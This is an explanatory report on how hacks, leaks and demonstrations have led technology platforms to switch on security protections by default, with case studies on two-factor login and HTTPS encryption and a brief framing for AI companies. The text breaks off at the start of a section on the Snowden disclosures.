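# How security incidents change the default settings of technology platforms, and what this suggests for AI

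## What a security default is and how an incident can change it

A default is the setting that a user or customer gets without choosing anything. On technology platforms such as email services, social networks, phone systems and online storage, some defaults determine how well users are protected. They control whether a login needs a second proof of identity, whether a stranger can open a shared file, or whether the company itself can read a message. A protection may sit for years in a menu that few people open, until a hack, leak or scandal becomes public and the company switches it on for everyone, or a government orders it to. Many other incidents, some of them larger, leave the defaults unchanged. AI companies now face the same choice, because they sell systems that act inside their customers' computers and accounts, and somebody has to decide what those systems may do by default.

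Everyday examples of defaults, from a Columbia Business School article, include the insurance that a car-rental company adds unless the driver declines it and the options a person accepts by clicking "next" through a software installation. An online photo album can illustrate a security default. In the first version, anyone with the link can look unless the owner finds the menu that limits the album to invited guests, so the protection is optional. In a second version, every album is limited to guests unless the owner opens it up, so the protection is the default. In a third version, the owner cannot open it up at all. This is a mandated default, meaning a protection that is on for everyone and that nobody can decline. The album company may choose to impose it, or a law or a gatekeeper may require it. A gatekeeper is a private body, such as a browser maker or a card network, that other firms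 need and that can set conditions for them.

A protection can be compulsory for users but voluntary for the company that runs it. A company that locks every album this year can unlock them next year if its only commitment is its own announcement. A requirement binds the company when it is backed by a penalty, such as a fine, a court order or loss of access.

### Why most people end up with the default

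The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people become donors only by registering (opt-in) with countries where everyone counts as a donor unless they register a refusal (opt-out). In the opt-in countries, consent rates ranged from 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, they were 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the rest. Other differences between Germany and Austria are hardly large enough to explain why the rate was 12 percent in Germany and 99.98 percent in Austria. The Dutch had also tried persuasion, posting more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people when they set up a national donor registry in 1998, but the consent rate did not change.

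Country comparisons leave room for other explanations, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They told 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to be donors, compared with 82 percent when the default was to donate and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one click, so the effort of filling in forms cannot explain much of the gap. The group without a default answered almost the same way as the opt-out group, which shows that many people who did not donate under the opt-in rule would have agreed if they had been asked to choose. An optional security feature may well go unused for the same reason, if most users would accept it but nobody has asked them.

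Registered consent does not always lead to a donation, though. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised actual donation from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16 percent, which is modest compared with a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in consent. Families object, and some hospitals lack the means to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed-consent laws, treats the default as one factor among many and recommends that governments also invest in transplant services. Similarly, in security, the share of accounts with a protection switched on measures take-up, and how much harm the protection prevents has to be measured separately.

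Organ donation may also be an extreme case. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, drawn from 35 articles with 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This is large for an intervention of this kind, compared with the pooled effect of 0.23 they cite for healthy-eating measures such as smaller plates. In the 38 comparisons involving a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. A check for unpublished studies suggested that, if anything, the missing ones had found larger effects.

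The effect of defaults varied widely across the 58 results. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and in two the opt-out version lowered take-up. Sampling noise accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, so defaults do work much better in some settings than in others. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects in consumer choices and weaker ones in environmental choices. They also tested three reasons why people keep a default. People may read it as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and dislike giving up (endowment), or want to avoid effort (ease). Defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment had larger effects. Ease made no measurable difference, but the studies hardly varied the effort required to opt out. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, replaced a tick-box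 refusal of organ donation with a notarized statement. A platform can also make opting out easier or harder, because it designs the settings menu.

People are less likely to follow a default when they distrust whoever set it, so a company's defaults may carry less weight as endorsements just after it has lost its customers' data. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that the effect of defaults shrank to little or nothing when people took longer to decide. Few people deliberate over a settings menu, which is some reason to expect strong effects in security. This guess can be checked against platforms' own figures on default two-factor login.

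None of this psychology matters much when a default is mandated, because every customer who stays uses the setting and the only decision left belongs to whoever controls it. An incident therefore has to persuade only a few executives or officials, while an awareness campaign has to persuade users one at a time.

### How an incident reaches the people who decide

Political scientists have studied that last step mainly in governments. The usual starting point is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) is a recent plain account. Kingdon describes policymaking as three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something policymakers should address. The policy stream contains the solutions that analysts and experts develop and compare. The politics stream consists of elections,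 lobbying by interest groups and shifts in public mood. Now and then the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who have put time and money into an idea, use the window to attach their favoured solution to a current problem.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that solutions may need to exist before policymakers start paying attention to a problem, because attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They write that many windows for major change open, but most close unused. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement. A feature that a company has already shipped as an option comes close to fitting that description.

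Unlike legislators, companies answer to customers and shareholders rather than voters, but Kingdon's model applies to them better than one might expect because it has roots in the study of organisations. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that Kingdon drew on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which describes organisations as short of time, unclear about their own preferences and staffed by people who drift in and out of decisions. The book also reports a recurring criticism that articles applying the framework, of which researchers published at least 334 between 2014 and 2022, use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. The framework is flexible enough to fit almost any case once the outcome is known.

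Incidents enter through the problem stream. Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push" before officials notice them, and that a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event, can supply it. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined the term precisely enough to count such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition, under which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community of interest, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. A data leak also fits the definition fairly well,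 although only the disclosure is sudden, since the intruders may have been inside for months.

Attention of this kind often fails to change policy. Most disasters bring a rise in critical coverage and official concern, but Birkland found that many never produce the mobilisation that puts a problem on the government's agenda. Even a problem that reaches the agenda may bring no new policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which command attention but seldom change the law because the issue is bitterly contested and each camp promotes its own account of the problem and its own remedy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Policy windows tend to open as experience with the same kind of failure builds up, rather than after a single event. They close quickly, at about the time the press and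 the public stop following the disaster and the recovery. People who expect an AI "warning shot" to force regulation assume it would follow the *Exxon Valdez* pattern, which others dispute.

A new rule may not be a good one, either, because disasters create political pressure to "do something" (Birkland, 2009), whether or not policymakers have drawn the correct lesson. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. Similarly, a platform can respond to an incident by publishing a safety page without changing the default setting.

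A precipitating incident is a publicly known harm or demonstration that the people who changed a default gave as their reason, or that closely preceded the change. Not every focusing event is a precipitating incident. Because precipitating incidents are by definition followed by a changed default, studying only these would greatly overstate how much incidents affect defaults, so the analysis also has to include incidents that changed nothing.

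### Five conditions to test

Research on defaults and focusing events together suggests five conditions that make a change in defaults likely after an incident. These conditions are hypotheses, since neither Kingdon nor Birkland proposed this list and the disasters behind their theories did not involve software settings.

1. The incident has a visible victim. Birkland's definition already asks for harm to a definable community, and a recognisable person or group gives reporters and officials somebody to speak about.
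2. People can name one missing control. "Strangers got in because the link needed no sign-in" points to a repair; "the company had a poor security culture" does not. The way people frame a problem narrows the range of solutions they consider.
3. A ready fix exists at tolerable cost. A ready fix is a protection that somebody had already built and tested when the incident occurred. This is Cairney and Zahariadis's point about timing, applied to products.
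4. One actor can switch the protection on for everyone. It may be the platform or a gatekeeper. Where thousands of separate firms must each act, the advantage of a default over a persuasion campaign largely disappears.
5. A legal power already exists, or a draft rule does. A regulator with authority over the matter can act without waiting for a legislature, and a legislature with a bill in hand can act while the window is open.

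The first four conditions should matter most for what a company does on its own, and the fifth for whether the result becomes binding. An incident that met all five but changed no defaults would be strong evidence against the list, as would a series of changed defaults where most of the conditions were absent.

The list of conditions has two weaknesses. First, it omits organised opposition, which blocks change after school shootings even though the victims are highly visible. Lobbying and commercial resistance have to be counted under the third condition, as part of the cost, which stretches the meaning of "tolerable". Second, after a company has changed a setting, hindsight will make the fix seem to have been ready all along and the missing control seem to have been obvious. Evidence from before the incident helps guard against this, such as a feature that customers could already turn on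 or a bill that had already been introduced. Such evidence can also suggest a rival explanation, that the company had planned the change anyway and the incident affected only when it happened or how the company announced it.

### Measuring how long a change takes

This report measures the speed of company and legal responses separately, because companies and lawmakers rarely act at the same time. Platform lag is the time from an incident's public disclosure to the firm's changed default. Legal lag is the time from public disclosure to a binding rule, measured both to the rule's adoption and to its entry into force. Both lags start at disclosure rather than at the intrusion because the public and officials cannot react to an incident they have not heard of.

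Suppose that in October 2020 a group of strangers works out how to guess the photo-album company's album links and begins copying family pictures. A newspaper reports the incident on 1 March 2021. Six weeks later, the company limits all albums to invited guests, and a legislature eventually requires every photo service to do the same or be fined.

| Event (invented) | Date | Time since disclosure |
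|---|---|---|
| Newspaper discloses the copying | 1 March 2021 | 0 |
| Company changes the default | 15 April 2021 | 45 days: the platform lag |
| Legislature adopts the rule | 1 September 2022 | 18 months: the legal lag to adoption |
| Rule enters into force | 1 March 2024 | 36 months: the legal lag to entry into force |

The five months of undetected copying count toward neither lag. The platform lag runs until the change is delivered, so if the company had promised it on 5 March and delivered it on 15 April, the lag would still be 45 days. For nearly three years, from April 2021 to March 2024, the company had the protection in place but no law required it to keep it. During that time, its competitors could leave their albums open unless a gatekeeper intervened.

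Some cases have only one lag, for example when a regulator orders a change that the company had refused to make, so the default changes only after the binding rule. In other cases the company never acts and no binding rule follows, so there is no lag to measure. An average that leaves these cases out will make the process look quicker than it is.

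## Mandatory two-factor authentication after account takeovers

An attacker can learn the password to an account without attacking the service itself. Many people reuse passwords, so criminals take lists leaked from one website and use a program to try them on others. They also use phishing, in which a fake login page collects whatever the victim types, and infostealers, which are malware that copies the passwords saved on a computer. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2024), in a letter about a wave of data thefts that year, described infostealers bundled with pirated software.

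Two-factor authentication, also called multi-factor authentication or MFA, requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent by text message, a code generated by a phone app, or a small hardware key. It blocks the easiest attacks, which are also common. A program can try a million stolen passwords overnight, but the attacker cannot easily obtain the second proof for each account. In *Software security starts with the developer*, the security chief of GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, wrote that most breaches begin with methods such as stolen credentials rather than exotic software flaws.

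Four companies changed their login rules after takeovers of this kind. GitHub appears twice in the table because it also owns npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made code.

| Company | Incident became known | Change | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 23 April 2013 | Second factor offered as an option, 22 May 2013 | 29 days, but the default stayed off |
| Ring | December 2019 | Required of every user, February 2020 | 7 to 12 weeks |
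| Snowflake | 30 May 2024 | On by default in new accounts, October 2024 | 4 months |
| Snowflake | 30 May 2024 | Required in existing accounts, final stage scheduled for August to October 2026 | 26 to 29 months |
| GitHub | November 2021 or shortly before | Required of the first code contributors, 13 March 2023 | about 16 months |
| GitHub (npm) | 14 September 2025 | On by default for new publishing tokens, 5 November 2025 | 52 days |

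### From an option to a requirement

On 23 April 2013, someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. Share prices fell sharply and then rebounded (Chapman, 2013, *Twitter security in crosshairs after AP account hijack*). Twitter had already faced a year of criticism for not offering a second factor, and the hijack intensified it (Carrier Management, 2013). The company began rolling out "login verification" 29 days later. Few firms design, test and ship a new login system in a month, so Twitter had probably begun the work earlier. The hijack may therefore have affected the timing of the launch more than the decision to add a second factor.

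The new feature protected only people who turned it on. Twitter therefore has no platform lag to measure, because its default did not change. Three years later, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) published a poll with more than 1,000 responses from journalists, the group whose accounts the hijackers had targeted. Many still did not use the feature. A poll of volunteers cannot give a reliable percentage for the profession, but it suggests that a famous hijack of a colleague's account was not enough to make many journalists change a setting.

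Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbells and home cameras, already offered optional two-factor authentication when strangers began taking over its customers' cameras. The takeovers caused a backlash in December 2019. On 18 February 2020, Ring announced that every user would need a one-time code at each login, a change that Threatpost's *Ring Mandates 2FA After Rash of Hacks* links directly to the backlash. A spokesperson told Morris (*Ring adds a vital security feature*, 2020) that the requirement would reach all users within the week. The case meets the first four conditions from the previous section almost perfectly. The victims were families in their own homes, people could name the missing control, the company had already built it, and one company could impose it on all its customers.

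Competition also pushed Ring to make two-factor authentication mandatory. Sophos' *Ring makes 2FA mandatory to keep hackers out of your doorbell account* points out that Google had announced a similar requirement for its Nest devices a week earlier. Ring would have looked careless next to its main rival if it had kept the feature optional. Its rule was strict about who had to comply, but it allowed codes by email, which do little for a customer whose mailbox has the same stolen password as the camera. Ring had also adopted the rule by choice and could have reversed it until 2023, when it became bound by a consent order, a settlement that a regulator can enforce.

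Companies pay Snowflake to store and analyse large amounts of data. In spring 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts and copy their data. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and criminals had held some of the passwords since November 2020. Mandiant's investigation, which SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* summarises, found that the affected accounts lacked two-factor authentication and that about 80 percent had credentials already known to have leaked.

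In its first public statement, on 30 May 2024, Snowflake accurately denied that a flaw in its product had caused the thefts, which put the blame on its customers. The letter from Blumenthal's office also blamed them, describing their old passwords and missing second factors as apparent gross negligence. But they had all bought a product with two-factor authentication turned off by default, which explains the same omission at so many separate organisations better than negligence does. Snowflake itself made the same omission on a former employee's demonstration account, which the thief also got into, although its internal systems were protected by a second factor.

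Within about a week of the disclosure, Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said in an interview published by The Stack, "It's clear that we have to do something about this." On 9 July the company began letting customers' administrators require a second factor for everyone in their account. In September it announced that this protection would be on by default for human users in accounts created from October. Accounts that programs use to exchange data were exempt. In December it promised that by November 2025 it would block password-only logins for both people and programs.

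Snowflake justified the December promise by citing a pledge it had signed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and did not mention the thefts. Taken alone, that announcement would suggest that a government initiative prompted the change, rather than an incident. Ramaswamy's remark in June is better evidence of the motive, because he made it before the company had prepared its public explanation. The pledge was voluntary in any case, since there was no fine for breaking it.

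The November 2025 deadline passed without the block. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out the replacement schedule. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the company required a second factor from everyone who used a password on its own web interface. The rule extended to all newly created users, whatever software they connected with, from May to July 2026, and to everyone else from August to October. This last stage had slipped from August after customers complained that the earlier dates were hard to meet. *Action Required* (2026), a notice from Keboola, which runs data services on top of Snowflake, gave 7 to 14 September as the final dates for the accounts Keboola operates. Trial accounts remain exempt, as do the "reader" accounts through which outsiders view shared data. According to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub*, customers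 can also postpone their own dates, so some accounts may not have made the change when the official window ends in October.

GitHub went furthest, although it started slowly. Late in 2021, attackers took over npm packages through developers' accounts that had no second factor, and in November GitHub promised to invest in the registry's account security. In May 2022 it announced that everyone who contributed code on GitHub itself would need a second factor by the end of 2023. It began enforcing the rule on 13 March 2023 (GitHub, *Raising the bar for software security*, 2023). Few companies in this position extend a rule beyond the product that failed, but GitHub applied the lesson from npm to its much larger main site, where the same kind of theft could have happened.

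### What the published figures measure

Companies' own figures agree with the expectation that defaults have strong effects in security, but they measure several different things.

Few people used two-factor authentication when it was optional. Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2020 put the share of active accounts with any second factor below 3 percent, more than seven years after Twitter introduced the feature. In May 2022, the share was about 16.5 percent of active users on GitHub and 6.44 percent on npm. GitHub's figure may be higher because programmers understand the risk better than most people and have more to lose. Twitter's figure includes joke accounts, bots and accounts that nobody would bother to steal, so it doesn't measure how well newsrooms or politicians protected themselves. The argument for defaults depends most on the people who would have agreed to use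 a second factor if the company had asked them, and these figures don't show how many there were.

Nearly 95 percent of the contributors whom GitHub required to use a second factor in 2023 complied, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). The rise from 16.5 to 95 percent is not directly comparable with the much smaller average effect of 27 percentage points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for opt-out defaults. GitHub started with the people whose accounts mattered most, such as publishers of software and administrators of organisations, who were probably keener on security than the average user. They also could not opt out without losing access, so the 95 percent measures how many wanted to keep using GitHub. The remaining 5 percent may include abandoned accounts as well as people who refused or could not manage the setup.

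GitHub also reported a 54 percent rise in adoption among all active contributors, including those who had not yet received the requirement. If that rise is relative to the starting level, most contributors may still have had no second factor in early 2024, even if nearly everyone who received the requirement complied. Multiplying the 16.5 percent of 2022 by 1.54 gives about 25 percent, but this estimate is rough because the 2022 figure covers "active users" and the reported rise covers "active contributors".

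Of these cases, only Google's has a figure for break-ins. In 2021 Google began turning on two-factor authentication automatically for about 150 million users who had not asked for it, and early in 2022 it reported that compromises among those accounts had fallen by half. This case is also the closest to a true default, because users could turn the protection off again. The fall is large for a change that required so little of users, but Google compared the same accounts before and after, and did not publish results for a matching group it had left alone. Other defences it improved during the same months could account for part of the fall. Google also began with accounts that already had a working recovery method. For people with no phone number on file, the effect could be smaller or lockouts more frequent.

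For a year, Snowflake's new accounts had two-factor authentication by default while many older ones did not. Comparing the two groups would have been useful, but Snowflake declined to give adoption figures when Cybersecurity Dive asked.

### Why companies enforce the rule in stages

If a protection already exists and works, a company could in principle turn it on for everyone overnight. Ring, whose users had phones, nearly did this. At worst, a failed login kept a customer from checking their front-door camera for an afternoon. A sudden switch would have caused bigger problems for GitHub and Snowflake.

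Mandatory two-factor authentication can lock out users who lose a phone or set up the code app wrongly, and support staff must then decide whether the person asking for help is the owner or a thief. Across millions of users, this could overwhelm a support department. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) described a plan to enrol users in groups, check lockouts and support requests after each group, and set the size of the next one according to what GitHub's staff could handle. Each user received about 45 days' notice. After the deadline, users could put off the setup for a week, starting when they next signed in, so that nobody came back from holiday to a locked account. Twenty-eight days after enrolling, they had to show that their second factor still worked.

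A quarter of users needed this last check to repair a faulty setup or replace a factor they had lost. Without it, many of them might have discovered the problem only when they could not log in. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third during the rollout, even though far more people were using it. GitHub credits its redesigned setup process, but it improved that process and imposed the requirement at about the same time, so its figures cannot be used to separate their effects. The figures do show, contrary to a common objection, that a mandate need not overwhelm the help desk.

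Automated accounts are harder to protect this way, because a program that copies sales figures into a database every night has no phone and cannot type in a code. Keboola told its customers that they could not add a second factor to such accounts or request an exception. The owner has to replace the password with a different method, usually a pair of cryptographic keys, one held by the program and the other by Snowflake. Any job that the owner overlooks stops running. Keboola moved its own cut-off from August to September 2026 because many of the people who would have to repair broken jobs would be away in the summer.

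Ring, Snowflake and GitHub had all built two-factor authentication before their incidents, yet they took anywhere from weeks to more than two years to make it mandatory. A quick change evidently requires customers' equipment to be ready as well as the fix, and a company that sells to other companies controls little of that equipment.

Delay leaves customers with old accounts exposed. Under Snowflake's first stage, a person had to use a second factor on the web interface but could still connect through a separate reporting tool with a password alone, and so could a thief with an old password. Existing users remained exposed in this way until the final stage reached their accounts, more than two years after the thefts. A company can shorten that period by starting with its riskiest accounts, as GitHub did, or by requiring a second factor on every route for a small group of customers before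 moving to the next group. Snowflake instead required it on one route for everyone first, which covered more people at once but protected each of them less.

### Where a second factor fails

Two-factor login stops an attacker who has only the password. Attackers who want a particular account can often get more than that.

Companies spent a decade persuading people to accept a second factor such as a code, but that default is now outdated because a code can be phished just as a password can. The victim types both into a fake page, and software behind the page passes them to the real site within seconds, before the code expires. Passkeys are designed to prevent this. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's phone, computer or password manager and works only on the genuine website, so the victim has no code or password to type into a fake one. GitHub counted nearly 1.4 million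 passkeys by April 2024, nine months after it began offering them. Microsoft (2026) made passkeys the default for the organisations that use its login service on 1 September 2026, and from February 2027 it will stop sending codes by text message and phone call to most users. Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026) warns the university's staff and students that even approving a login by tapping a notification in an app is not fully phishing-resistant.

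Attackers can also break into an account after its user has logged in. At login, the website gives the browser a small file that identifies it for the next hours or weeks, so that the user need not log in again for every page. Malware on the computer can copy this file, and the attacker can then use the copy to get into the account without a password or code. A passkey does not prevent this, because the theft happens after login. Websites can shorten sessions or tie them to one device. GitHub was investigating device-tied sessions in 2024, and in December 2025 it introduced two-hour sessions for people publishing on npm (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

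Account recovery is the third weak point, and strict rules increase its use because more users lock themselves out. The company must then let somebody in without the usual proof, and an impostor can ask for the same help. Attackers can also exploit enrolment. Snowflake warns that some people who normally log in through their employer's system also have a forgotten password with no second factor attached. A thief who finds that password can log in and register their own phone as the second factor.

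### npm and the exceptions to the rule

All of these weaknesses matter on npm, where an attacker who steals one account can infect thousands of other people's programs. In 2022 GitHub began requiring a second factor from maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependent packages. The registry's most important publishers therefore already had this login protection when attackers struck in September 2025.

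Early that month an attacker phished the programmer Josh Junon and put malware into 18 packages that he maintained. A week later a worm called Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads by itself, appeared. It hid in a script that runs automatically when somebody installs a package. The script searched the victim's computer for credentials, including npm tokens, which let a program publish packages without a person logging in. With a stolen token the worm could publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counted 195 compromised packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

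The worm did not have to defeat the second factor, because tokens were designed to let machines skip it. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published that month, therefore concentrated on tokens. It also promoted trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package directly from a named automated build process, so there is no long-lived token to steal. GitHub had introduced this on npm in July 2025 and had meant to let it spread at its own pace, but it wrote that "attackers have shown us that they are not waiting." The evidence that the incident influenced GitHub is unusually good, because the fix and a slower plan for its rollout already existed, and only the plan changed. GitHub later confirmed that Shai-Hulud had led it to speed up the rollout.

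In mid-October 2025, GitHub cut the default lifetime of new publishing tokens from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90 days, where there had been none, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025). On 5 November, it made the second factor the default for new tokens that could publish. GitHub had planned to cancel the oldest type of token on 19 November but did so on 9 December, 86 days after learning of the worm.

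But the November change made an exception for automated systems, which could not type in a code. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) introduced a "Bypass 2FA" box, unticked by default. Anyone who stole a token with the box ticked could gain lasting control by using it to create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package. GitHub removed those powers on 31 July 2026, nearly nine months after creating the exception. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) called them one of the registry's largest openings for attackers with stolen credentials. The Hacker News (2026) reported that bypass tokens will next lose the ability to publish directly. A program will still be able to submit a package, but a person will have to approve it with a second factor before the public can download it. Heglas (2026), in *Rok po Shai-Hulud*, a review of the year since the worm,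 tells publishers to be ready by January 2027.

Over the same year GitHub began to assume that some thefts would succeed and to limit what a thief could do next. It listed the new defaults in July 2026. An influential npm account now cannot publish for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a thief. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages, waits three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes, because malicious releases are often discovered by then. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 of npm's software no longer runs installation scripts unless the user allows them. That default would have blocked Shai-Hulud's way of spreading, whichever accounts it had stolen. GitHub made the change about ten months after the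 worm, and had to weigh the benefit against disrupting popular packages that need such scripts to install properly.

In October 2026, GitHub had to fix trusted publishing, the method it had recommended to solve the token problem. Trusted publishing identifies a build process partly by its project's name. If the owner gives up that name, a stranger can claim it, and npm will then trust the stranger's builds. This left more than 1,500 packages open to hijacking, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Under GitHub's new default, the link between a package and a project expires after 48 hours unless npm has validated it.

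## Encryption switched on by default after attacks and surveillance disclosures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It mostly works without users noticing, so turning it on by default is less likely to annoy customers than requiring two-factor login, which adds a step for every user. The obstacles are more often slow connections, business partners who are not ready, or governments that want to read the data.

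Companies have turned on three kinds of encryption by default, and each shuts out different people.

| Kind | What it protects | Who it shuts out | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit (HTTPS) | Data travelling between a browser and a website | Strangers on the same Wi-Fi, internet providers, anyone tapping the cable | The website's owner, and a court that can give the owner orders |
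| On the device | Data stored on a phone or computer | A thief or police officer holding the locked device and, in some designs, its manufacturer | Anyone with the passcode or with access to online copies |
| End to end | Messages between sender and recipient | Everyone in between, including the platform | Anyone who gets into the sender's or recipient's device |

When a traveller emails a photo over HTTPS from an airport, the other passengers and the airport's internet provider can't see it. The email company can still open the photo, and a court can order the company to hand it over. If the traveller uses an end-to-end encrypted app instead, the app's owner can hand over only scrambled data. Police forces have therefore objected far more to end-to-end and device encryption than to HTTPS.

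### Gmail after the Aurora intrusion

On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed an intrusion from China, later known as Operation Aurora. The attackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. A few hours after the disclosure, Google began turning on HTTPS for all Gmail users, according to the Associated Press's *Google's Gmail adds security after China hacking* (2010). Until then, Gmail had encrypted only the login page unless the user asked for more encryption.

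But the attack had little to do with the decision. Gmail had offered HTTPS as an option since its launch, and in 2008 Google added a setting that kept it on permanently. In June 2009, 38 researchers published an open letter asking Google to turn it on for everyone. One of them complained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Open letter to Google* (2009) that Google had hidden the option where few people would find it. Google replied the same day, in Whitten's *HTTPS security for web applications* (2009), that it was planning to move small samples of users to HTTPS to see whether their email slowed down, and that it intended to make HTTPS the default if the trial went well.

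Gmail's engineering director, Sam Schillace, confirmed this account after the switch. *Google, China, and Lawful Intercept* (2010), a computer security researcher's blog post, quotes him as saying that the new default had been in the works for about six months and that the attacks prompted only its announcement: "The Gmail team decided, why wait?" The attacks probably brought the change forward by weeks or months.

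As far as Schillace knew, HTTPS would not have stopped the attackers either. Google had also found separate break-ins to dozens of activists' accounts, which it attributed to phishing or malware on the users' own computers. HTTPS prevents neither of these, but it does make it harder for a government to read email crossing networks on its territory, which was a different but real danger to the same activists. An incident can therefore speed up the adoption of a useful protection that has almost nothing to do with what went wrong.

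Users could still turn HTTPS off, and Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, suggested that people who trusted their network might do so for speed. The speed argument soon weakened. By July 2010, Google had found that encryption took up less than 1 percent of its servers' processing load and less than 2 percent of network traffic, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook boosts security with SSL encryption*. Google still kept the opt-out for four years after making HTTPS the default, until Lidzborski (2014) announced in March 2014 that Gmail would always use HTTPS.

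### Firesheep and Facebook

In 2010, most large websites encrypted a user's password at login but not the pages that followed. With each page request, the browser sent the cookie that kept the user logged in, also unencrypted. On an open Wi-Fi network, anyone within range could use a laptop to copy that cookie and enter the account. Security specialists had known this for years. In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that reduced the attack to a few clicks.

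Firesheep was a demonstration, and its release did not depend on anyone losing an account. Butler and Gallagher (2010) said in *Firesheep* that they released it because companies knew of the problem and ignored it. By 9 December, people had downloaded it 919,997 times. It still counts as a focusing event because it revealed possible harm. It also made the missing control obvious, since anyone with a laptop could repeat the attack in a café and see which websites were vulnerable.

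The first companies to respond were small and technical. Three weeks after the release, Butler and Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that four of the roughly two dozen websites the tool recognised had protected new logins, including GitHub and Dropbox. Microsoft's Hotmail had added HTTPS as an option. Butler and Gallagher thought this inadequate because more than 300 million users would have to learn that the setting existed.

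Facebook, which drew most of the press attention, also introduced encryption as an option. It told Adweek that it was already testing encrypted access and hoped to offer it "in the coming months." Rice (2011) announced the opt-in setting on 26 January 2011 in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*. By then, the uprising in Tunisia had given Facebook another reason to hurry. Facebook had reportedly used HTTPS that month to protect accounts there, when the authorities were believed to be deleting dissidents' pages, according to eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*. Firesheep did not give Facebook the idea, and events in Tunisia may also have influenced the timing.

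Facebook took much longer to make HTTPS the default. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook switches on secure browsing for all users* reported that the company began moving users to HTTPS in November 2012. On 31 July 2013, Facebook announced that everyone now had it by default. The platform lag was 25 months to the start of the change and 33 months to its completion. Before the switch, about 35 percent of users had turned HTTPS on themselves. That is far above the 3 percent of Twitter accounts that ever had a second factor, perhaps because turning on HTTPS took one tick and no further effort. Even so, almost two-thirds of Facebook's users remained exposed to a widely publicised attack that the setting would have protected them from.

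Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) describes what stood in the way:

- Outside developers' games and apps ran inside Facebook's pages, and browsers refuse to show unencrypted content within an encrypted page. Facebook gave the developers 150 days to upgrade.
- Setting up an encrypted connection takes up to two extra round trips between the user and the server. From Vancouver this added about 40 milliseconds, but from Jakarta it could add 600, on top of a connection that might already be slow. Facebook had to place servers closer to its users and reuse existing connections.
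- Some older mobile phones and mobile networks could not handle HTTPS at all. In July 2013, about a fifth of traffic to the mobile website was still unencrypted.

These were real problems, and Google had an easier job because its email service ran few outside apps. But a 150-day deadline for developers does not explain a two-year delay. Facebook had let users opt in to HTTPS throughout, and having that option probably reduced the pressure on the company to make HTTPS the default.

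Facebook began its migration to default encryption seven months before the first newspaper reports based on Edward Snowden's documents, so those reports did not prompt it to start. Its announcement in July 2013 came eight weeks after the reports.

### The Snowden disclosures

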